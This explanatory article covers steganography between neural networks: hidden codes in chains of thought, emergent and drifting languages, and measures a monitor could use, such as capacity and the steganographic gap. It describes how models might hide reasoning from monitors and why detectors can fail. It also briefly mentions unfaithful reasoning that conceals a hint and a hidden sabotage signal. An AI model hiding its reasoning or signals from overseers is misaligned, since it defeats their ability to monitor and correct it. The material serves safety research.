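# Steganography between neural networks, and whether text messages are easier to interpret than activations

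## What neural networks pass to one another

Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, so that an onlooker does not realise there is a message. Between neural networks, it means hiding information in the text or other data that one network produces and another uses. The subject belongs mostly to AI safety. One of the easier ways to oversee language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, is to read what they write while working towards an answer. If that text can contain hidden information that readers miss, reading it is a less reliable form of oversight than it seems.

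The sender is the network that produces a message, and the receiver is the network that uses it. They may be the same model at different times. The monitor is the person or model that reads the messages to oversee the sender and receiver.

### A model reading one sentence

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the eight words here would probably be one token. The model turns every token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the position of "is" into a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and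 Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this design, the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models.

To finish the sentence, the model needs the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but the word "Texas" doesn't appear in it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude first activated internal features representing Texas and then used them to reach "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the later computation depended on the Texas step. One part of the network had therefore passed an intermediate result to another as numbers, and nobody reading the text would have seen it.

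Finding such a step takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies models learn in training as arriving "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

A language model writes one token at a time, using attention to draw on all the tokens before it. In each layer, every position gets a key and a value. Later positions compare the key with their own queries, and the better the match, the more of the value they take in. The keys and values for "Dallas" stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them in what is called the KV cache and reuses them. Raschka, in *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs*, built a cache for a small model of 124 million parameters and got roughly a fivefold speed-up, though the cache uses more memory with every token.

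Raschka also checked that the model wrote exactly the same text with the cache as without it. This means the same model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. So when a model continues its own writing, the only thing it has added for its later steps to use is its choice of words.

### Text, chains of thought and raw activations

The most familiar kind of message between models is text. For example, one model might search a company's files and write half a page of findings that a second model uses to draft a letter. The second model receives the text but none of the activations that produced it.

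A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is also a message, although the same network sends and receives it. The model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do for each token. For a long enough calculation, it therefore has to write down intermediate results and read them back later. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a short research proposal, uses "chain of thought" for any arrangement in which a system's outputs come back to it as inputs, including dialogues.

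*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) gives a reason for overseers to care about this channel. If a model could carry out a harmful plan only by reasoning across many tokens, the absence of such reasoning from its chain of thought is evidence that it is not carrying out the plan. This argument fails if the chain of thought can contain that reasoning in a disguised form.

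Networks can also exchange activations instead of words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that uses both. One network receives an activation from inside a model and writes an English description of it. Another receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Networks can share KV caches as well. Lockwood notes in *KV cache* that DroidSpeak, a Microsoft Research system, reuses them across fine-tuned variants of a model (copies that have had some further training).

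Text could carry far less information than activations or caches. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas an activation consists of thousands of numbers, and a cache holds keys and values for every layer and position. Text is also the only one of these channels that a monitor can read directly.

### The prisoners and the warden

*Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, dates the scientific study of steganography to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed it as a problem about a prison. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only by notes, and a warden reads every note. If the warden finds anything in code, both go into solitary confinement. They therefore need notes that read like ordinary ones but carry information the warden doesn't notice.

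In the networks' case, the sender is Alice, the receiver is Bob and the monitor is the warden. The comparison is imperfect because prisoners know they are hiding something, but Simmons's practical interest was in machines. According to Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles without revealing where they were, and each side had to study how the other's equipment might secretly transmit other information. Like these sensors, which have no intentions, a network may hide information without meaning to. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* stresses that information can end up hidden from human readers without deception or any grasp of what those readers know. Training only has to reward wordings that happen to help the receiver.

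Text can hide information because language has many ways of saying nearly the same thing. The proposal's example is hunger, which can be expressed as "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack". If four sentences would do equally well, the choice among them can carry two bits. Ten such choices carry twenty bits, enough to single out one value in about a million. Anderson imagines Alice writing a letter with a program that uses a secret key to compute one bit from each sentence and beeps when the bit is wrong. Alice rephrases when it beeps, at about every other sentence, and still ends up with a perfectly good letter.

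The warden can alter messages as well as read them. Anderson calls such a warden "active" and gives the example of an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased. The censor had kept the literal meaning but destroyed the coded message, and the reply revealed that the correspondents were using a code.

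Hopper and colleagues define exactly how well hidden a message must be. A scheme is secure if no warden with realistic computing power can distinguish traffic containing hidden messages from ordinary traffic appreciably better than by guessing, even after collecting as many samples of ordinary traffic as time allows. They prove that such schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, Alice and Bob share a secret key, and Alice can draw freely on samples of ordinary, somewhat unpredictable messages. A language model is a good source of such samples. The proof applies to schemes that somebody designs and doesn't establish whether a network would ever learn one.

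Encryption is easy to confuse with steganography, but it hides only a message's meaning, not its existence. Being caught sending an encrypted message is often enough to get the sender into trouble. Anderson gives the example of a soldier caught exchanging enciphered messages with a hostile government. Similarly, a monitor who finds a block of random letters in a chain of thought at least knows where to start investigating.

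A watermark is a mark added to a text to show its origin, such as which model wrote it. Whoever adds it will often say so publicly, whereas a steganographic message is hidden and can be about anything. The two categories overlap. Anderson uses the term steganography for the story that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks, had ministers' word processors encode each minister's identity in the spacing between words. That mark was secret, but it identified the source of a text, as a watermark does.

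Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may pick answer B because the user hinted at B, then write a derivation of B that never mentions the hint. This misleads the monitor, but the text contains no hidden message for a receiver to decode, and another derivation would have served just as well. In steganography, the exact wording carries information that the receiver loses if the wording changes.

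### Carrying a value and computing with it

Even among messages that do contain something a monitor cannot read, Schulz and colleagues separate three behaviours that people often run together.

In steganographic messaging, the sender takes a value it already has and hides it in other text, called the cover text. Suppose a model's instructions contain the digits 4, 1, 6 and 5, and its cover text is a soup recipe whose first four sentences name four, one, six and five ingredients, respectively. A second model can recover the digits if it counts the ingredients in each sentence.

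In encoded reasoning, a model computes step by step in a form the monitor cannot read, without trying to make the text look innocent. For example, a model asked to add 4, 7, 5 and 9 might write "teal otter brick lamp", where the words stand for the running totals 4, 11, 16 and 25. The model uses each word to work out the next total. The monitor cannot follow the sum, but it can easily see that the words are not a normal answer.

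In steganographic reasoning, the model also computes step by step in a form the monitor cannot read, but it hides the steps in text that appears to be about something else. For example, a model might be given the same four numbers, asked for a soup recipe, and need only the last digit of the total. It can record the last digit of the running total as the number of ingredients it names in each sentence. It names four ingredients in the first sentence. To write the second, it looks back at that four, adds 7 to get 11, and names one ingredient. It then adds 5 and names six ingredients in the third sentence. Finally, it adds 9 to get 15 and names five ingredients in the fourth.

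The recipe at the end can be identical to the one in the messaging example. The two cases differ in whether the model used its earlier sentences to arrive at the later ones, and reading the recipe can't show this. Schulz and colleagues test for it by changing one hidden value partway through and checking whether the later values contain errors that match the change.

The difference between hiding values and hiding reasoning affects how much planning a monitor could miss. A model that can only carry hidden values must have computed them elsewhere, either in text that a monitor could read or within the limited computation behind a single token. A model that can also hide its reasoning could plan at length in text that a monitor reads without detecting the plan, and the argument from absence holds only if this is ruled out. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic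 reasoning in a production model.

Older papers use these terms differently, which matters when comparing their results. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) use "encoded reasoning" only for steps that a model hides by steganography, which is close to what Schulz and colleagues now call steganographic reasoning. Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which came between the two, treats steganography as one form of encoded reasoning and excludes the borderline case of a model that simply reuses words in a constructed language.

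That exclusion is reasonable for a definition of steganography, but the excluded case can still occur. It is a private convention, a way of using words that the sender and receiver share but outsiders do not. "Teal otter brick lamp" is a crude example. A subtler one would keep ordinary grammar and vocabulary but change what a handful of words mean. A monitor could misread such a message with complete confidence, even though the message has no disguise and perhaps no secret.

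The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that if two networks have to communicate in natural language, something has to push them to use it "in the same sense as humans do". Requiring English limits which words the networks can send, but the receiving network could still use those words differently than a human would.

Can a readable message hide the part that matters, and if so, how much of it? If it can, is reading the message still easier than analysing the network that wrote it? The alternative to reading is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts and activations. Anthropic itself says the established tools for this produce complex objects that "trained researchers need to carefully interpret". Reading may therefore still be easier even if messages can hide important content. A monitor who misses a tenth of what a message carries may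 still understand far more than someone starting from the activations, unless the missing tenth is what the oversight was meant to catch.

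## Why networks trained together can depart from ordinary meanings

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that shows how a signal can acquire a meaning. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players earn a reward if the receiver chooses it. Two networks that train together on a shared task are in much the same position. Many experiments use a version of Lewis's game called the referential game, in which the receiver must identify the thing the sender saw. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) sums up Lewis's point as the claim that a signal's meaning is nothing more than the convention the pair settles into.

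### Five animals and 120 perfect codes

Suppose the sender sees a picture of a dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep, each equally often, and can send any one of those five words. The receiver then presses one of five buttons, each standing for an animal. There are 3,125 ways to assign a word to each picture, but most use the same word for at least two animals and so cause mistakes. Huttegger (2007) explains in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that the players avoid all mistakes exactly when the sender uses a different word for each state (here, each animal) and the receiver reverses the assignment. In this example, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 codes meet that condition, including the one that uses the words with their ordinary English meanings.

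Another of the 120 uses "cat" for dogs, "horse" for cats, "cow" for horses, "sheep" for cows and "dog" for sheep. If the receiver presses the dog button whenever it gets "cat", and so on, the pair never makes a mistake. It gets the same reward as an English-speaking pair, so the reward does not favor English during training. Huttegger calls this problem the "curse of symmetry", a name borrowed from the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

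A monitor who reads the words as English would be right one time in five on average across the 120 codes, which is no better than guessing. In 44 of the codes no word has its usual meaning, and a monitor who checked a few messages against the pictures would soon notice. But ten others swap one pair of words and leave the remaining three with their usual meanings, so a monitor would be right 60% of the time and might well trust the English reading.

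Once a pair shares a perfect code, neither player can change it alone without losing reward. This is as true of English as of the other 119 codes. If two networks start with English and can do the task perfectly in it, they gain no reward by switching to another code. Networks are more likely to depart from ordinary meanings if they start without a language, or if using words in some other way earns more reward than their English does.

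### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN, a system that converts images of one kind into another, developed an early example of a code that nobody designed. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph G(y).

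Training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly they are doing. Part of the loss comes from two further networks, the discriminators, which try to tell generated images from real ones. This pushes F to produce maps that look real. Another part, the cyclic consistency loss, measures how much an image changes on a round trip:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term is small only if G can rebuild the photograph from the map alone. An ordinary map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. F drew a realistic map with a faint pattern that encoded the missing details. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as plain grey, but G reproduced the dots perfectly. The faint pattern became visible when the researchers increased the contrast in parts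 of the map that looked blank.

The pattern was also fragile. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed it. To check that the pattern carried content, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. The receiver adapted along with the sender, and as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G output a photograph the researchers had chosen.

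F corresponds to Alice in the prison story, G to Bob and the discriminators to the warden. The loss rewarded reconstruction and penalised anything that didn't look like a map, and a faint pattern satisfied both conditions, though secrecy was never a goal. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map image an additional channel to hold the extra information.

### Codes invented from scratch

Researchers in emergent communication study what happens when networks have to invent a language. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner has to report two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, but cannot see it. An answerer sees the object but doesn't know which properties the questioner must report. They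 exchange single symbols, which have no meaning at the start, over two rounds. Both earn a reward if the questioner gets the two properties right.

With 64 symbols each, the pair scored 100% on the training objects, but the answerer's replies mostly did not depend on the questions. The answerer sent two symbols that together identified the whole object, like an entry in a codebook. The pair had no such codes for objects held back from training, and scored 25.6% on them.

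The researchers then reduced the questioner to three symbols, enough for one per property, and the answerer to twelve, enough for one per value. The pair still didn't use them that way. The meaning of an answer depended on the question and on the other answer, and the score on new objects was 38.5%. Stable meanings appeared only when the researchers cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. For example, symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to the question about colour. The score on new objects rose to 74.4%.

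All three codes were perfect on the training objects, so the reward didn't distinguish between them. The restriction on the channel made the last one readable. But the results on new objects suggest that regular, language-like codes have the advantage of being able to describe combinations the pair has never seen.

Invented codes can also be hard to translate. In *Neural Babel*, a sender had to convey a rule such as "red and circle" in a list of 12 numbers, and a receiver used the list to decide which objects fitted the rule. The receiver was right 99.56% of the time. A third network, trained on over a million examples to turn the lists into written rules, got the whole rule right only 38.17% of the time. Some of the errors came from the third network rather than the code, since 39% of its outputs weren't valid rules.

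### Drift away from English

Language models start with a language, so experiments that begin with English are closer to their situation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela linked a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one and trained them together. The first network's reward depended only on the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, not on the quality of the English.

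The researchers measured both languages with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times, yet the second network correctly began its German sentence with an older man. One pair of networks came to use "punk" to mean "child", writing it in 15 of the 35 cases where the human-written English had "child", although no training sentence connected the two words.

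The German could improve without the drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network, so that its English couldn't change, and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37. They also added two terms to the reward, one for how probable the message was as English and one for how well it matched a photograph of the scene. The English score then stayed between about 24 and 26, and the German score rose to about 28, higher than without the added terms. The photograph mattered because some words still changed meaning when the researchers rewarded only probable English.

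In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) explain that agents rewarded only for the task have "no incentive to preserve the initial language structure". They measured the effect in a version of Lewis's game where objects have five properties with five values each. Their networks started with a partly learnt language and scored about 65% both on the task and on using the right words. Training for the task raised both scores, but the task score ended higher, so the receiver sometimes understood words that were wrong in the original language.

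Networks trained together can develop a private convention even when their messages are grammatical and true. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker network to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener network could pick it out. When the speaker invented its own code, the listener network chose correctly 98% of the time on the harder pairs of scenes, while human listeners chose correctly 50% of the time, the rate for guessing. In a stricter version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. When training adjusted only how the speaker ranked the captions, humans scored 92% and the listener network 88%. When training also adjusted the networks that processed the pictures for the speaker and listener, the listener network reached 96% and humans fell to 88%.

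In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a human could only guess which one was meant. The trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the caption had come to mean something more specific, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Such a convention was possible because choosing between two pictures takes only one bit, and a choice among five captions can carry more than two.

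*Xeno-Interpretability (2026)*, which reviews this work, treats training models to cooperate as a further problem beyond letting them exchange messages, because the sender and receiver can adapt to each other. This can also happen whenever training updates a model that reads its own chain of thought, since the same network writes and reads the text.

### Three pressures on a message

One reason networks can depart from ordinary meanings is that training rewards them for conveying information their messages don't openly carry. CycleGAN's receiver needed roof details that a map cannot show, and Lazaridou's listener needed a distinction that the caption didn't make. Something similar may happen when a language model learns to solve problems that its existing way of writing doesn't help with. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies reinforcement learning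 with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by trial and error on problems whose answers can be checked. The paper proves that this method permits unlimited drift in the chain of thought, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, does not. In its experiments, drift arose specifically on new kinds of problem that the original model could not solve.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the expected reward. In the translation experiment, by contrast, keeping the English close to normal improved the German, probably because the tasks differ. A good English sentence contained what the German translator needed, but the most useful text for an unfamiliar problem may be unlike anything the original model would write. Strange wording doesn't prove that there is a hidden code, however, because some of it may carry no information.

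Penalties on visible content can produce codes even when the information would be easy to state. If training penalises any mention of a certain plan in the chain of thought but still rewards the plan's results, a model scores best by using the plan under another name. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision (2025)* reports this kind of substitution. CycleGAN was under the same pressure, because a discriminator could have spotted a map with roof dots drawn on it.

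Length limits encourage models to fit more meaning into each word. The result can still be easy to understand, as when a system mentioned by Lu and colleagues shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". Tighter limits can lead models to invent words. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe one of ten images so that another model could identify it. When limited to one word, GPT-4o invented up to 64% of its words, some transparent, such as "Surfdog", and others opaque, such as "Zylo". When allowed two words, it almost stopped inventing them.

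The researchers also told GPT-4o to devise a concise language. With descriptions of about ten characters, it identified flags 89% of the time, compared with 79% in ordinary English. A receiver that didn't know about the new language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on pictures of geometric objects. These models were following instructions and had no training on the game, so the experiment shows that they can make such codes but is weaker evidence about whether length limits would lead them to learn one.

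A training experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking (2026)* gave a less worrying result. A penalty on every token cut the average length of a small Llama model's answers to school maths problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The model lost reasoning it needed and did not develop an equally good shorthand. It had only one billion parameters and was trained this way for only 50 steps, so a larger model might do better with more training.

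### What holds language in place

Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict human text, gives the sender and receiver the same starting language. Lewis thought that people could settle on one of many equally good codes because it stood out to them. His example, which Huttegger retells, was a scarecrow sunk to its chest in quicksand as a warning to others. English stands out in this way for language models, and departing from it can make communication fail at first. In the five-animal game, if the sender swaps "dog" and "cat" before the receiver has adapted, their success falls from 100% to 60%.

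Shared pretraining can also help models understand codes that outsiders don't. Carmeli and colleagues told models to invent covert languages without sharing the dictionaries. When GPT-4o was both sender and receiver, it identified the right flag 71% of the time and the right photograph 60%, compared with 10% for guessing. These scores were about 30 points higher than those of the best pairs of different models. Two copies of a model can evidently agree on some word choices that another model is less likely to understand, and a person may do no better.

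Having to choose whole words also makes a code harder to develop. In CycleGAN, training could calculate how a tiny change to each pixel of the map would affect the rebuilt photograph, so a code could develop in small steps. A word such as "dog" can't be changed slightly in the same way, so reinforcement learning usually has to test complete messages and make the words in successful ones more likely, which gives a much noisier signal. This slows the search for a code but doesn't prevent it, since Kottur's invented languages and Lee's drifting English both came from this kind of training.

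Learning by trial and error can also get stuck. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games (2025)* describes a simple model in which the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals. The sender draws a ball to choose a signal, and success adds another ball of the same kind. The receiver learns in a similar way which act to choose for each signal. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games (2021)*, this almost always produces a perfect code when there are two equally likely states. About 9% of simulated runs fail with three states, 21% with four, and 59% with eight. In the failed runs, the players settle on signals that cover more than one state and remain only partly successful. These rates don't apply to neural networks, which learn differently, but they show that a code may be hard to find even when it is rewarded.

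### Hidden codes without an intention to deceive

Ray's 2022 proposal, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, describes how training might produce a hidden code. In the proposed setup, a model sees a hint about the answer at the first step of its reasoning but not at later steps. The model writes many chains of thought, and training reinforces the ones that end in correct answers. A penalty keeps the model close to its original way of writing.

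At first, incidental choices such as synonyms and punctuation are unrelated to the hint. Some of them will correlate with it by chance in the successful chains, and training will strengthen the correlation. The later steps can then use those choices to recover the hint. The penalty pushes the pattern towards places where the original model had no strong preference, and a reader is unlikely to see anything unusual there. The pattern can develop even if the model has no information that anyone is reading.

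A commenter on the proposal pointed out that hiding information anywhere in the text incurs a penalty. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Suppose the original model would write "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack" equally often, and the new model chooses between them based on a yes-or-no hint. The divergence is one bit, the same as the information sent. Ray agreed that every change is penalized, but replied that hiding information in choices like this still incurs the smallest penalty.

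Another commenter asked why a model wouldn't just state a useful fact. That depends on how likely the original model was to state it. If the original nearly always would have, stating the fact adds almost no divergence from it, and a code has no advantage. If the original would have stated it in only one chain in a thousand, always stating it adds about ten bits of divergence, compared with one bit for the code. Ray's mechanism therefore works only if an open statement is improbable or something else in training penalises it.

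*Some negative steganography results*, a post from December 2023, tested whether training would produce even a one-bit code. In one experiment, GPT-2-large received the word "red" or "blue" and completed a film review. A second model read the review without the colour word and guessed the colour. The two models were trained together, and GPT-2 earned a reward when the guess was right. The second model's accuracy never rose above 50%.

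The other experiment was closer to Ray's description. GPT-3.5-Turbo was told whether a user was over or under 40 and then answered the user's requests, and a classifier predicted the age group from the answers. The experimenters kept the answers for which the classifier was right and GPT-4-Turbo detected no obvious hint, then trained GPT-3.5 on them. After several rounds, the classifier was still no better than chance. When they allowed obvious hints, its accuracy passed 70%.

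One likely reason for these failures is that the sender's wording is unrelated to the secret at the start of training, so the receiver can only guess, and its guesses give the sender no guidance. In a control run of the film-review experiment, the researchers put colour-related words into some of GPT-2's initial training reviews. With this starting point, both models learned to use the words.

The post calls this weak evidence, since it comes from a couple of days' work by someone with little expertise in reinforcement learning. A commenter noted that no version of the set-up had produced a hidden code to compare with the failures. The post's author later added that another paper, *Hidden in Plain Text*, had produced hidden codes in similar conditions, and that these seemed very easy for people to understand. The author suggested that this success might be due to better training and to secrets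 that were more naturally related to their cover texts. If so, codes may be most likely to develop from associations the networks already have, and a monitor has a better chance of guessing those associations if people share them.

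## Measuring how much a message hides

The researchers in the film-review experiment could tell that no code had developed because they knew the secret. An overseer reading a working model's output usually doesn't know whether there is a secret or what it would be. Researchers have tried to measure hidden information by comparing a text with texts that hide nothing, by counting the bits a receiver can recover from it, and by checking how much the text improves the receiver's decisions.

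### Comparing a text with innocent ones

The cryptographer Christian Cachin gave the classical definition of a well-hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, state it with two probability distributions, P₀ for innocent texts and P₁ for texts with hidden messages. A scheme is ε-secure if

D(P₁‖P₀) ≤ ε

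where D is the KL divergence, the measure behind the penalty in Ray's proposal. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and no statistical test can tell the texts apart. Hopper and colleagues consider only wardens with realistic computing power, whereas Cachin's definition covers wardens with unlimited power.

Suppose innocent writers use "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20%. A sender who hides a random bit in each choice, with "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, uses each word half the time. The divergence is about 0.32 bits per choice. If half of all writers are hiding something, a warden who sees one word and suspects everyone who writes "large" is right 65% of the time. With twenty such words, the best possible guess is right about 93% of the time. The sender can escape detection by using a code that still produces "big" 80% of the time, but each choice then carries at most 0.72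 bits on average instead of one.

The warden has to know how often innocent writers use "big" to catch the cruder code. Nobody has a comparable reference for a model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that anyone collecting innocent chains of thought for one must already know which ones are innocent. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a reference from one model may not suit another. Even a perfect reference can't help detect a scheme with zero divergence, and such schemes can be built in practice.

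Without a reference to compare against, evaluators have often asked another model whether a chain of thought looks illegible or suspicious. This method can miss coded text that looks normal and flag strange wording that is a harmless by-product of training.

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is another possible warning sign. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) proposes using it to detect hidden messages, on the grounds that hiding information makes a text more complex. But the increase in perplexity may be small. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) considers a model fine-tuned to hide bits in its choice of tokens and derives a lower bound on the perplexity this causes. The bound never exceeds two, the perplexity of a choice between two equally likely tokens, no matter how many bits each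 token hides. The paper concludes that the field needs detectors that don't compare normal and steganographic distributions.

### Counting hidden bits

The 0.72 bits in the example is the entropy of the choice between "big" and "large", a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. The same limit applies to whole texts. According to *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025), if a model's output must keep its ordinary distribution exactly, the average number of hidden bits cannot exceed the entropy of that distribution, so a sentence that the model was certain to write can't hide anything.

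Roger and Greenblatt estimated the entropy of answers from Llama2-7B-Chat by adding up the uncertainty in its next-token probabilities at every position. Its answers to varied instructions averaged 1,274 bytes and about 783 bits of entropy, and its answers to maths questions averaged 807 bytes and 521 bits. Both sets of answers had a little over 0.6 bits of entropy per byte.

The average answer to an instruction could therefore hide at most about 98 bytes of arbitrary data. If the sender first compressed its secret with the same model, those 783 bits would be enough for a second answer of the same length. A practical code would hide much less, because a lot of the entropy lies in what an answer says, and a sender that also has to answer well can't choose that freely. A sender could exceed the limit by departing from its usual distribution, but that would make the message easier to detect.

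*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) measures how close a code comes to the limit on how much a text can hide by dividing the number of hidden bits by the text's total entropy. For example, a random string of six characters from a set of 32 contains 30 bits, and hiding it in an average Llama answer would use less than 4% of the answer's entropy.

A hidden message may not survive the journey, especially if a paraphraser rewrites the text on the way. To measure how much gets through, Roger and Greenblatt hid random messages of n bits and recorded the fraction f that the receiver recovered perfectly. They estimated the capacity, the average number of bits that get through, as

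C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The first term is the receiver's uncertainty before it reads the text, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the message has four bits, so there are 16 possibilities, and the receiver recovers it half the time (n = 4, f = 0.5). When the receiver decodes "0110", there is a 50% chance that this is right. Otherwise the message could be any of the other 15. The formula gives

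C = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂ 30 ≈ 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits

If the receiver recovers half of the four-bit messages, the capacity is less than two bits because the receiver can't tell which of its readings are correct. This matters less for long messages. At the same success rate, a 30-bit message has a capacity of about 14 bits, close to half its length. If the receiver recovers only one four-bit message in 16, which it could do by guessing, the capacity is zero.

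The formula counts every imperfect reading as a complete failure, so it can underestimate how much information gets through. Suppose a 30-bit message always arrives with exactly one bit wrong. Then f is zero and the estimated capacity is almost zero, but the receiver has narrowed about a billion possible messages down to 30, which amounts to about 25 bits of information.

Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates. The first treats each bit as a separate channel with its own error rate. It greatly underestimated the capacity of some codes because it ignores that errors often occur together. In the four-bit example, it would give 0.65 bits instead of 1.05. The second counts how many messages arrive with no bits wrong, one bit wrong and so on. It gave the highest figures, mostly by fitting noise, and estimated a capacity of 0.1 bits for random data that contained no message. The choice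 of method made little difference to their results.

Capacity works well for testing a known code, because the experimenter chooses the secret and can check what the receiver recovers. An overseer who suspects a code in a real chain of thought can't make this check, because they don't know the secret. Capacity also counts all bits equally, even though a single bit that signals whether to sabotage a program could be more harmful than thirty bits that encode a serial number.

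### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues reason that Alice and Bob exchange secret notes so that they can act on them, and that hidden reasoning matters because it changes what a model does. The effects of a hidden message should therefore appear in the receiver's decisions, even if the text looks entirely ordinary.

They measure these effects with usable information, a quantity that depends on the reader. They extend the idea from work by Xu and colleagues in 2020. In Shannon's standard theory, enciphering a text needn't destroy any of its information. But a reader who can't break the cipher can't use that information, just as someone who reads only English can't use the information in a French note.

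To measure it, an auditor chooses a question with a known answer Y and gives the reader some background X. The reader answers once with only the background and once with the message Z as well. The auditor can score the answers in any way that suits the purpose. If the score is accuracy, the usable information is

I(Z) = best accuracy with X and Z − best accuracy with X alone

"Best" means the highest accuracy that any reader in a given class can reach. In practice, this might be the accuracy of one model with its most effective prompt.

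The auditor measures this for the receiver and for a sentinel, a trusted reader that is about as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

The normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

A normalised gap of 0 means the message helps both readers equally, and a gap of 1 means it doesn't help the sentinel at all. The gap is negative if the sentinel benefits more.

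Cachin's comparison is a special case in which the auditor's question is whether a text contains a hidden message. The receiver always answers correctly, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. In the "big" and "large" example, the warden's accuracy rises from 50% to 65% after one word. The normalised gap is 1 − 15/50, or 0.70, compared with 1 for a perfectly hidden message.

### A code for coin flips

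With no real cases of steganographic reasoning to study, Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on simulated ones. In one, a model had to work out whether a coin finished on heads or tails after a series of flips. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models, penalizing them for writing "heads" or "tails" in their reasoning. The prompt supplied code words to use instead. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A third, trained without the penalty, used ordinary words.

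The researchers then gave the finished reasoning to different pairs of models and made them answer immediately, so that any gain came from the text. Reasoning from the model with four code words raised that model's own accuracy by 0.52 (52 percentage points) and raised the accuracy of the sentinel, the model with two code words, by 0.37. The gap was 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15. The normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52, or about 0.29, which means the sentinel gained about 29% less from the text.

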